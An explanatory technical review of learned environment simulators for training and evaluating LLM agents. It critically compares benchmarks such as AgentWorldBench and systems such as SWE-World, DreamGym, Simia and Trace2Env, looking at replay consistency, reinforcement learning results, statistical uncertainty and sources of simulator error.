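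*Qwen-AgentWorld* introduces AgentWorldBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Its 2,170 samples cover the same seven domains as the Qwen simulator. To create them, the Qwen Team had five strong models attempt tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments. The team took the first turn, the last turn and three turns in between from each text-based attempt, then kept a random half of all samples. The first turn shows how well a simulator starts without any history, and the last turn shows how well it keeps track of the most history.

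The judge compares the prediction with the real observation and scores it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Format:** the reply has the right structure, such as valid JSON or a correct shell prompt.
- **Factuality:** file contents, search results and returned values are correct.
- **Consistency:** the reply agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** the reply resembles the real environment in style and behaviour.
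- **Quality:** nothing important is missing, and there is no padding.

The final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the predictions were right.

The judge compares the two texts more or less strictly depending on the content. If the history determines the output, as with a calculation or a file the agent just wrote, the prediction must match exactly. Anything that existed before the agent started, such as the version of a preinstalled compiler, only has to be plausible and correctly formatted. Run-time details such as process numbers only need the right format and a value in the valid range.

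These rules are fair when a simulator has no access to the compiler version. But they also require the contents of existing source files only to be plausible, so a simulator can score well for inventing a file even if the real file contains the bug and the invented one doesn't.

### The scores, and later results

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best average, 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.25. Search was the hardest domain for every model, since imitating a search engine requires knowing what is on the web. The best score there was 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software repositories. Factuality was the weakest dimension, while format and consistency were the strongest. This is a problem for agents because a false reply that is well formed and fits the history gives no sign that it is wrong.

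To check whether the results depended on the judge, the Qwen Team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score the same predictions. Gemini gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 (1 means an identical order). The team chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was best at telling real observations from simulated ones in a blind test. However, the 16 models' average scores ranged from about 43 to 59, and close agreement across that range doesn't establish which of two models is better when they are only 0.46 points apart.

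The team that built the benchmark also built the winning model. The model's training data came from different sources than the test data, but the last stage of training rewarded it for high scores on the same five dimensions that the benchmark measures. General models such as GPT-5.4 were not trained this way. Results from other groups are therefore useful. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four of the seven domains with the same judge.

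They also tested their own system, Trace2Env. Instead of training a general model, it gives the model a reference file of rules and sample exchanges extracted from old records, and a list of facts about the current attempt, which Trace2Env updates after each action.

| Simulator | Terminal | Software | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, larger model | 57.73 | 68.49 | 50.98 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 53.69 | 66.29 | 51.80 |
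| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 55.76 | 65.87 | 54.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 60.65 | 63.50 | 52.50 |
| Trace2Env with GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.42 | 70.59 | 59.55 |
| Trace2Env with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64.12 | 70.17 | 57.85 |

The specially trained model still beats the prompted ones on software, but no longer on terminals. Trace2Env beats it in all three domains. Its terminal result is the most impressive, because the reference file came from only 20 separately collected attempts. For software, Long and colleagues had to build the file from attempts at other tasks in the benchmark itself, which probably made those predictions easier.

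None of these scores measures how the simulator's mistakes affect its later predictions, because it always continues from a real history. In the text domains, the actions also come from Claude models, and a weaker agent would send the simulator stranger commands.

### Replaying a whole attempt

The consistency ratio from *From Word to World* measures a simulator's accuracy over longer interactions. Li and colleagues take the actions an agent chose in the simulator, replay them in the real environment, and divide the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. The ratio leaves out the success rate inside the simulator, which can be high even when the same actions fail in the real environment. When Long and colleagues prompted a general model to simulate the household tasks of ALFWorld, an agent succeeded on 97% of them in the simulator,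 but only 3% of its action sequences worked on replay. The agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment was 93%. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded on 88% of tasks in the simulator, and 85% of the replays worked.

The table shows results for Li and colleagues' five environments. SciWorld is the set of science experiments, and TextWorld is the text adventure. The fine-tuned simulator has 7 billion parameters, and its consistency ratio is an average over seven agents.

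| Environment | Exact match, best prompted model | Exact match, fine-tuned simulator | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | none, single calls only |

The simulator predicts single steps more accurately in WebShop than in TextWorld, but it is much more accurate over whole attempts in TextWorld. Many of the TextWorld mismatches are harmless, because the same room can be described in different words. The WebShop errors are mostly in the search results, where an agent may choose a product that the real shop doesn't list. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

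The ratio has its own weakness, because it compares totals and ignores which tasks the agent solved. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 200 WebShop tasks, using the simulator from *From Word to World*. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop, and 24 of its simulated attempts worked on replay, so the ratio was 0.83. But only 10 tasks were in both groups. The other 14 successful replays were for tasks the agent had failed in the real shop. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in reality that are also solved on replay, which here is 10/29, or 0.34. The agents ran at temperature 0, so random word choice explains little of the difference.

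Neither ratio works for an agent that never succeeds in the real environment. On TextWorld, an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved none of the 200 real tasks but recorded 85 successes in the simulator.

Replay can also be too strict because the list of actions is fixed, so the agent can't respond when the real environment returns something unexpected. If a simulated shop lists the right lamp under the wrong product number, the recorded click fails in the real shop, although an agent looking at the real page would click on the correct number. Replay also requires the real environment to be available in the same starting state, which Li and colleagues' survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes as an obstacle to using such measures in new domains.

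### Replacing the environment

A software simulator can be tested by letting the agent respond to its output and then checking the agent's finished code with real execution. Sun and colleagues used this test to compare trained and prompted simulators, changing only the source of the agent's execution output. The resolve rate fell from 68.4% with real execution to 60.2% with the best simulator, SWE-World's 72-billion-parameter model. That is 41 fewer issues, a 12% drop. The agent resolved 55.2% of issues with the specially trained 32-billion-parameter model and 59.4% with GLM-4.7, a strong general model that was only prompted. The 4.2-point difference isn't conclusive, since its standard error is about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent, but it provides no evidence that the trained model is better. Training may still have helped the 32-billion-parameter model a great deal,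 but the comparison can't show this because it doesn't include the same model before training.

A more serious gap is the lack of a run with neither real nor simulated execution output. An agent can resolve some issues just by reading and editing code, but we can't tell from these figures how many. Suppose it would resolve 50% that way. Real execution would then add 18.4 points, and the 72-billion-parameter simulator would add 10.2, or 55% as much. If it would resolve 58% that way, real execution would add 10.4 points and the simulator only 2.2, or 21% as much.

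*How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes a no-simulator baseline in a test of lookahead. The agent proposes five actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and the agent picks the action whose predicted result it rates highest. The researchers divide the agent's reward by the reward it gets with perfect predictions. With Gemma-4-31B as the agent in WebShop, this ratio was 0.90 with no simulator, 0.94 with a fine-tuned simulator and 0.60 with a prompted one. Without the baseline, the test would not have shown that the prompted simulator lowered the agent's reward.

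The replacement test also measures how helpful the feedback is, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy. SWE-World's transition model sees the reference patch. If its simulated error messages point to the correct fix more clearly than real ones would, the resolve rate goes up while the simulation becomes less faithful.

### Similar text, different usefulness

Huang and colleagues directly measured the difference between harmless and harmful errors by altering WebShop pages in two ways. They removed either products the agent didn't need, which left its next action unchanged, or the product it was looking for, which made that action impossible. A higher score means that the altered page is closer to the original by that measure.

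| Measure | Irrelevant products removed | Target product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on the agent's next action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The first three measures give a higher score to the page that makes the task impossible, because it has lost less text. Only the last two, which are based on what an agent would do next, rank the pages correctly. AgentWorldBench's judge has instructions to penalise missing information if it is critical, and might do better than GPT-4o did here, but which product is critical depends on what the agent is trying to buy.

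Training on BehR also shows that replay results can improve with almost no gain in exact-match accuracy. The WebShop simulator matched real pages exactly 79.05% of the time before this training and 79.19% after, while for Qwen3-8B the number of real successes that survived replay rose from 10 to 14 out of 29. That is a gain of only four tasks, and for GPT-5 the pairwise ratio barely moved, from 0.73 to 0.74.

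In the TextWorld results from Ashok and colleagues, simulators that scored higher on similarity were less useful to the agent. A judge rated similarity from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B, a simulator without training or examples scored 3.45, a fine-tuned one 4.10, and one that retrieves similar past steps 4.20. The agent's relative reward fell in the same order, from 0.63 to 0.57 and 0.55. Two other models showed the same pattern, with smaller differences in reward. The pattern didn't hold in WebShop, where fine-tuning gave the best results on both measures. Ashok and colleagues also tried the text measures BERTScore and BLEU, but left them out of their main results because the scores hardly varied between runs in which the agents behaved very differently.

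Averaging accuracy over steps can also mislead, because a single error can decide a task. Long and colleagues describe an ALFWorld attempt in which the agent tried to put down a tissue box with the command `put`, which the environment doesn't support. The prompted simulator reported that the box was in place, and its later outputs were consistent with that error. The attempt succeeded in simulation but failed on replay. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the valid command `move`, and finished the task.

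In software repair, too, the simulator with the higher average score can lead the agent to a worse result. Suppose an agent runs code 12 times while working on the `kernS` bug. One simulator predicts the first 11 outputs perfectly, scoring 100 each time, but then predicts that the script works when it still crashes, and scores 0. Its average is 92, and the agent submits a broken patch. Another simulator gets the line numbers wrong in every error message and scores 85 each time, but the agent finds the right fix. A benchmark that samples turns may also miss the decisive one. Under AgentWorldBench's sampling rule for text domains, a given turn in the middle of a 25-turn attempt has about a 1 in 15 chance of being included.

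## Do agents trained in a learned simulator do better in the real environment?

In most tests, training in a learned simulator raised an agent's score in the real environment. When researchers repeated the training with real feedback, the two agents often scored within a few points of each other. The clearest exception is ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, where agents trained in a simulator scored lower in all six of one group's comparisons.

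Comparing an agent's scores before and after simulated training shows whether the training helped. To measure how much better or worse the simulator is than real feedback, researchers also need a second agent that gets the same training on real feedback, and many experiments don't include one. "Real" here means the benchmark's own software, so WebShop counts as a real environment even though its purchases are simulated.

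### Learning from attempts made in a simulator

Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that resolves 6.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had two much stronger models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, attempt issues inside SWE-World, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 5,700 attempts that the reward model passed. The fine-tuned model resolved 52.0% of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

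Most of that increase comes from imitating stronger agents. The two scores also come from different agent frameworks, so the increase is somewhat less precise than it looks. To isolate the simulator's contribution, Sun and colleagues collected another 5,700 attempts by the same two models in real containers and trained a second copy of the agent on them.

| Training attempts | Number | Resolve rate |
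|---|---|---|
| From real containers | 5,700 | 51.4% |
| From SWE-World | 5,700 | 52.2% |
| From both | 9,300 | 53.8% |

The agents trained on simulated and on real attempts differed by four solved issues out of 500, so training on simulated output did no measurable harm. The agent trained on a mixture of both did slightly better, but its training set was also larger. A run on 9,300 simulated attempts would be needed to tell whether the real data or the extra data helped. In Dockerless, fine-tuning on attempts from a plain Linux installation likewise matched fine-tuning on attempts from full containers.

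A simulator with a measurable error rate can produce equally good training data partly because fine-tuning teaches the agent to produce only the thoughts and actions in each attempt. A false error message remains in the context, but the agent doesn't learn to write it. If the message misleads the strong model badly enough, the patch fails and the reward model should discard the attempt.

The reward model misses some wrong patches. At its measured precision of 0.779, about 1,260 of the 5,700 attempts would end in one, though the true number could differ because precision was measured on different issues. These attempts can still contain many sensible steps, such as finding the right file and reproducing the bug.

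Sun and colleagues didn't collect control attempts in which GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 had no execution output. If the agent had learned equally well from those attempts, the simulated output would have been harmless but unnecessary.

### Reinforcement learning on predicted test results

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the agent no longer has a stronger model to copy. Sun and colleagues continued from the fine-tuned agent, with the 32-billion-parameter transition model supplying execution output and a reward model of the same size supplying verdicts. The agent made four attempts at each of 32 issues per update. Its score for attempt $i$ was

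$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

where $G = 4$ and $R_i$ is the predicted verdict, halved if the agent never submitted its patch. If one of four submitted attempts passes, it scores 1 and each of the others scores −1/3. Unlike the group formula described earlier, this one doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't inflate small differences.

The 32-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 52.0% to 55.0%, a gain of 15 issues, and a 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 25.6% to 30.0%, a gain of 22. These gains can't come from imitation. The final grades came from real tests run in containers.

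Sun and colleagues compare the 55.0% with FrogBoss-32B, which trained on real execution and resolves 54.6%. The difference is two issues, and the agents had different training data. The study has no run with the same agent and issues in real containers, which a direct comparison would need.

The conditions also favoured the simulator. All the issues used for reinforcement learning came from the three public collections with working containers, which had also supplied the simulator's training records. The 16,550 newly collected issues, many of them presumably from projects that are hard to build, were not used in this stage. The result shows that predicted feedback can replace real feedback on familiar kinds of projects, but developers need it least there because working containers already exist.

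### Shops, households and websites

DreamGym offers the broadest comparison of simulated and real reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, which uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. On each benchmark, they trained all six combinations with real feedback only, with simulated feedback only, and with simulated feedback followed by a short period of real practice. The table shows the average success rate over the six combinations.

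| Benchmark | 80,000 real transitions | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, agents trained in the simulator did about as well as agents trained in the real environment, scoring higher in two of the six comparisons and lower in four. On ALFWorld, they scored lower in all six, by 2.1 to 8.8 points. One possible reason is that ALFWorld accepts only certain commands. If the simulator accepts `put` where the real environment requires `move`, the agent learns to use a command that always fails in the real environment.

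The result was the opposite on WebArena, where simulated practice beat real practice in all six runs, by an average of about nine tasks out of 165. Success rates were still low. Chen and colleagues write that they exceed 30%, but their results table lists values from 9.1% to 14.5%. Real practice was also a weak baseline, since it hardly worked at all, partly because WebArena has no dependable way to reset its sites between attempts.

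The most useful result for developers comes from combining simulated practice with real training. Agents that practiced in the simulator and then trained on 5,000 real transitions outperformed agents trained only on 80,000 real transitions in five of six WebShop runs, by 6 to 10 points, and in four of six ALFWorld runs, by smaller margins. The 5,000 excludes the records used to train the simulator. If there were 20,000 of these, the most that Chen and colleagues tested, the total would be 25,000, still less than a third of 80,000.

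DreamGym also changes which tasks the agent practises on, and this accounts for much of its success. After each round, the simulator writes new variations of the tasks that are most informative for the current agent. It finds them by the variance of the rewards over $n$ attempts:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2 = \bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$$

The second equality holds because every reward is 0 or 1, so the average reward $\bar{r}$ is the success rate. $V$ is 0 when all attempts succeed or all fail, and peaks at 0.25 when half succeed. A task that the agent solves in four of eight attempts therefore produces more variations than a task it solves in one of eight, which has a $V$ of 0.11.

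Without these new tasks, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. The full system's figures match the GRPO runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent on WebShop and the 3-billion-parameter one on WebArena. Those agents reached 65.0% and 7.3% when trained in the real environments. If this test used them, training in the simulator without new tasks was clearly worse than real training on WebShop and no better on WebArena.

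Such tasks are hard to create for a real website, because someone has to check that each one is feasible. A simulator can make up the pages that any reasonable task requires. The new tasks are therefore a benefit of simulation, but they don't show that agents learned as much from simulated pages as they would have from real ones.

### When simulated practice beat the real environment

On OfficeBench, which tests office work with documents, calendars and email, an agent did better after practising in a simulator than in the real environment. Li and colleagues, who built Simia, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 attempts at office tasks. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote both the agent's actions and the environment's replies for these attempts, starting from 76 examples. The researchers then trained the agent with 64 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that used one application,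 either in the real office environment or with o4-mini simulating it. The test tasks required two or three applications.

| Stage | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice with o4-mini as simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Fine-tuning on the outputs of stronger models again accounts for most of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so training in the simulator would beat training in the real environment by only about two tasks in one set and three in the other.

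Li and colleagues suggest that o4-mini's more detailed error messages helped, as in the earlier lunch break example. Fuller messages help the agent succeed during practice, which gives reinforcement learning successful attempts to learn from. The tests used the real environment with its terse messages, so at least some of the skill carried over.

The explanation rests on one worked example. In the simulated run, o4-mini also decided whether the agent had succeeded, and a more lenient or more consistent judge could have helped as much as better error messages did. Training one agent with real error messages and simulated verdicts, and another with simulated error messages and real verdicts, would separate the two effects.

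For customer service, Li and colleagues report only small gains from reinforcement learning in a simulator. On τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent rose from 49.3% to 51.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent rose from 40.1% to 42.8%. They did not compare this with training in the real environment, because the benchmark itself uses a language model to play the customer.

Training in a learned simulator can improve an agent on one benchmark and make it worse on another. In an outside test, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) evaluated Simia's 8-billion-parameter agent on several benchmarks in *EnvACE*. On τ²-Bench, it scored 38.5%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On BFCL-v4, a broad test of function calling, its score fell from 44.0% before training to 19.8%, and on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks it fell from 42.1% to 1.5%.

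Even within τ²-Bench, the gains came from the airline and retail domains, which Simia had simulated. In the third domain, telecoms, the agent's score fell from 20.8% to 15.1%. This drop may partly reflect a habit of writing function calls in one format. Training on simulated attempts evidently made the agent better at a specific job and worse at others, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of real attempts could do the same.

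### Control instructions and invented worlds

The Qwen Team tested its simulator, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, in three settings. The first was OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle chores such as scheduling, email and file management. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw data. The team varied the files, accounts and goals in a small pool of real OpenClaw attempts to create 4,000 simulated tasks, each with a checklist for judging success. It then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent on these tasks.

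| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| With Qwen3.6-Plus as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| With Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen3.6-Plus is a general model that was not specially trained as a simulator. Because the tasks were the same, its near-zero effect suggests that the gains depend on the quality of the simulated replies, not just on extra practice. The comparison did not include a run in the real OpenClaw environment.

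The second setting was tool use through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting language models to outside services. Training in the plain simulator made little difference there. A 35-billion-parameter agent went from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark with 32 applications. When the simulator's prompt also contained control instructions, the agent scored 36.1% after training. These percentages fit 35, 34 and 39 solved tasks out of 108.

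On MCPMark, which has 127 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with plain simulation and to 33.8% with control. The improvement varied by category. Success rose from 28.6% to 47.6% on tasks with the PostgreSQL database and from 25.0% to 42.9% on tasks with the note-taking service Notion. It stayed at 17.4% on GitHub tasks, and the agent still solved none in the Playwright category, named after a tool for controlling a browser. In the WebArena category, which also involves a browser, success rose from 33.3% to 38.1%.

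Control instructions create obstacles, such as service errors, that the agent has to learn to notice and recover from. They also give the simulator a lot of information about the environment, including which final state counts as success, because the Qwen Team derives them from attempts that Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed with real services.

The Qwen Team attributes the failure of plain simulation to a lack of such grounding. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from better-informed predictions, and the obstacles may matter less than the term "control" implies. A run with the facts but without the obstacles would show how much the obstacles matter. These gains required successful real attempts by stronger agents, even though the trained agent never copied their actions.

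In the third setting, the agent searched for information in invented worlds. The Qwen Team built 1,000 of them, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, such as a ranking of smartphones that don't exist. A language model turns a database query into a question for the agent, and running the query gives the correct answer. The simulator generates both the search results and the web pages.

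The test was WideSearch, 200 tasks in which an agent has to fill in a table from the real web. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of the required entries that it found (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A 35-billion-parameter agent's score for single cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and its score for complete rows rose from 13.7 to 24.2. None of the facts in training were true, so the agent must have improved at searching and assembling what it found.

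A second copy of this agent trained with a live search engine and scored 45.6 on single cells. The comparison covers the first 60 training steps, and the agents' behaviour is more informative than the 4.7-point difference in their scores. Both agents went from about five searches per task to about 3.5, so both learned to write more precise queries. The agent trained in the invented worlds also went from opening and fully reading 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the one trained with live search dropped to 1.5.

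The agent learns to open pages because the simulator is instructed to withhold answers from its search results. An agent that relies on the hints in those results leaves gaps in the table or guesses, and gets little reward. Opening the pages provides the missing facts, so training reinforces it. When live search results already contain the fact, opening a page adds a step without increasing the reward, and the agent learns to skip it. Thorough reading helps on WideSearch, where one table can need dozens of facts.

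This doesn't make invented search results better than real ones in general. An agent that answers simple questions would waste time opening four pages for each. The two agents must also have practised on different questions, because no live search engine can answer a question about a phone that doesn't exist. A short program could also remove the answers from live search results before the agent sees them. If an agent trained that way also learned to open more pages, the benefit would come from withholding answers, which doesn't require a learned simulator.

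### Simulators that fill in the blanks

All the simulators discussed so far write their replies from left to right. In July 2026, *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, from the company Patronus AI, tested masked diffusion models instead. Such a model starts with every token of the reply hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in an order determined by the model. For example, it can fill in a delivery date near the end of a record first and then write the earlier fields to agree with it.

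To train such a model, software hides a random share $u$ of the tokens in a real observation, and the model has to recover them from the visible ones, the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u}\sum_{k\ \text{hidden}} \log P_\theta(w_k \mid \text{visible tokens}, h_t, a_t)\right]$$

The factor $1/u$ compensates for the smaller number of terms in the sum when few tokens are hidden.

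The experiment compared two simulators: SDAR-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary language model more than three times as large. Both were trained on the same 239,403 trajectories. Three small agents, with 1.2 to 7 billion parameters, then trained with each simulator on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (the science experiments) and AppWorld, in which agents operate everyday applications. None of these environments was in the simulators' training data.

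The agents that practised with SDAR-8B did better than those that practised with the larger Qwen simulator in all nine combinations of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. For example, Mistral-7B went from 3.3% to 48.4% on ScienceWorld after practice with SDAR-8B, and to 33.3% after practice with the Qwen simulator. These are the best results from a search over training settings, which can make a method look better than it is. But the agents that practised with SDAR-8B also did better in 31 of 33 comparisons in which both runs used the same settings.

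Records of the training runs suggest why. As the first section showed, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. This happened in 47.3% of groups with the Qwen simulator and 34.6% with SDAR-8B, so SDAR-8B produced about a quarter more useful groups. More varied replies make the attempts diverge, so some succeed while others fail. SDAR-8B also mentioned nonexistent objects in 3.9% of turns, compared with 8.7% for the Qwen simulator, but it was worse at listing results over several pages and keeping identifiers unchanged.

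The large increases over the untrained agents should be interpreted more cautiously. Mistral-7B solved 1.7% of ALFWorld tasks before training and 34.3% after, and the 1.2-billion-parameter agent went from 5.7% to 53.6%. Agents that start so low often don't know which commands an environment accepts, and they would learn this from almost any sensible practice. The main results include no agent that practised in the real environments, so they show which of two simulators is better but not how close either comes to matching practice in the real environments.

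### One model that predicts and acts

Developers can teach the agent itself to predict the results of its actions instead of building a separate simulator. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent only on predicting single observations. Without further training, its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.5% to 67.9%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also improved on tasks unlike any in its prediction training, for example from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval.

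After the training, the agent was also right more often when it stated what it expected a command to do (78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%). In one task, it had to route mail to a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the address. Before the training, the agent assumed that the server chooses a route before it checks the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the check comes first and added the address to the list of valid recipients.

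The starting point makes some of these gains look larger than they are. The agent was an internal checkpoint, and the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size scores 65.4 on Claw-Eval without any prediction training. On that benchmark, the warm-up only brought the checkpoint to about the level that ordinary further training had already reached. A control with the same amount of reinforcement learning on an unrelated reasoning task would help show whether prediction itself matters.

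*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* has better controls, since it compares the same agent with and without a prediction stage before ordinary reinforcement learning. The prediction stage raised final success from 81.0% to 87.9% on ALFWorld and from 38.0% to 43.7% on τ²-Bench. How the agent learned to predict mattered as much as whether it was taught to, since plain fine-tuning on prediction led to only 80.4% on ALFWorld and 40.3% on τ²-Bench.

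EnvACE, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains an agent without the real environment. One model writes a function call, then writes the reply that the environment might give, and continues from there. At the end, another language model judges the attempt, and the reward applies to both the actions and the invented replies, which are never compared with real ones.

An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 36.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 31.2% after standard GRPO. With two separate models, one to act and one to reply, the score was 35.5%. Using a single model for both, which is the idea behind the method, therefore accounts for only 1.2 points of the 5.5-point gain.

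### Checking an action before taking it

A simulator can also help an agent that has finished training. The agent proposes an action, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent proceeds or reconsiders. Li and colleagues report in *From Word to World* that such checks improved GPT-4o's results on WebShop by 5.5%. But a simulator can make results worse. In the WebShop tests by Ashok and colleagues described earlier, a well-trained simulator helped slightly with choosing actions, while using a prompted one gave much worse results than using none.

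EnvACE extends the idea to whole attempts. Before acting in the real environment, the agent itself simulates two attempts at the task, criticises both, and writes a short summary to guide the real one. Rehearsing with EnvACE's trained model raised the average score over τ²-Bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL from 36.7% to 40.9%. Rehearsing with the untrained base model raised it only to 36.8%, so extra thinking time alone doesn't explain the gain.

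However, the improvement on τ²-Bench, from 31.4% to 38.0%, starts from a low baseline. Xu and colleagues ran this test once, with more randomness in the agent's choice of words than in their main evaluation, where EnvACE's agent scored 36.7% without rehearsing. The 38.0% score with rehearsal is 1.3 points higher than that.

The agent averaged 38.5% when it saw its first rehearsal before starting the second, which was worse than with two independent rehearsals. This is plausibly because mistakes in the first rehearsal influence the second, whereas independent rehearsals are less likely to share mistakes.

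### How far the numbers can be trusted

Many of the differences are no larger than chance could produce. For a resolve rate $p$ on $N$ issues, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 500 issues and a success rate near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. SWE-World's gain of 3.0 points from reinforcement learning is slightly less than one standard error of the difference, and its smaller agent's gain of 4.4 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the agents issue by issue would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only the totals.

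DreamGym's deficit on ALFWorld appeared in all six combinations of three models and two algorithms, and so did its advantage on WebArena. This consistency makes both findings more convincing than a single run would. The six runs on each benchmark share a simulator and test tasks, so they aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference in the same direction in all six.

Repeated training would help more than larger tests. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents when it is rerun with different random seeds. Sun and colleagues report one run per agent. The Qwen Team averages its OpenClaw scores over three evaluations, and Xu and colleagues average most of theirs over four. Averaging reduces the randomness from testing but not from training, because every evaluation uses the same trained agent.

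Nearly all the trained agents are small open models, with 1.2 to 35 billion parameters. The exception is a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent that trained in the invented search worlds. Its score for single cells rose by 3.9 points, from 70.1 to 74.0, while the 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose by 16.3 points. The difference may mean that the benefit shrinks as agents improve, or it may reflect the stronger agent's smaller room for improvement. For complete rows, the larger agent rose from 45.7 to 51.7, closing 11% of the distance to a perfect score, and the smaller agent closed 12%.

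In most of these experiments, the simulator was at least as large as the agent it trained, and often much larger. Qwen-AgentWorld has 397 billion parameters and its OpenClaw agent has 35 billion, while Simia used o4-mini to train agents with 7 or 8 billion. A large simulator can pass on knowledge through its replies, such as how a calendar reports a conflict. Developers of the most capable agents have no larger model to use, so their simulators would need to get that knowledge from records of real execution.

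## Where do a simulator's predictions go wrong, and how do errors grow over a long task?

Simulators make wrong predictions for several reasons, and a larger model fixes only some of them. For example, a model of any size can't read a file that isn't in its input. Errors can also compound over a long task, because the agent acts on a false reply and the simulator then continues from it.

### Invented facts

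Many replies contain facts that nobody could work out from the request, such as a shop's stock or a customer's address. A simulator with no record of the fact makes one up. Li and colleagues prompted general models to simulate the online services in StableToolBench. None of the models matched a real response exactly, and word overlap with the real responses (F1) never exceeded 14%. Adding three examples to the prompt didn't help.

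The fine-tuned model reached 79% word overlap, probably because the recorded calls taught it the services' formats and most common replies. Training on records can therefore correct much of this error, but it can't supply a value that appears in none of them.

### Forgotten and contradictory state

A simulator can also contradict its earlier output. In Patronus AI's experiment, the masked diffusion simulator was worse than the ordinary language model at keeping identifiers unchanged. An agent that creates a record under one number and later finds it under another may conclude that its action failed.

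SWE-World's transition model, which doesn't receive the history, can likewise repeat an import error after the agent has installed the missing library.

A simulator needs to do a lot of checking to keep the state consistent. The Qwen Team examined 129 of its simulator's reasoning traces and counted 1,347 places where the model wrote "Wait!" and rechecked something, or about 10 per reply. Terminal replies had the most, averaging 16.9. Because the traces come from selected demonstrations, these counts indicate how much checking goes into a good prediction but not how many contradictions remain.

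### Missing information about the starting state

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the opening description doesn't list what is inside a closed drawer, even though the contents determine what the agent sees when it opens the drawer. Li and colleagues therefore gave their simulator the full starting state of ALFWorld and of the science experiments, including facts hidden from the agent. This may be one reason the simulator's exact-match accuracy was nearly perfect in those two environments but much lower in TextWorld, which doesn't provide a complete starting state. Harmless differences in wording also explain some of the gap.

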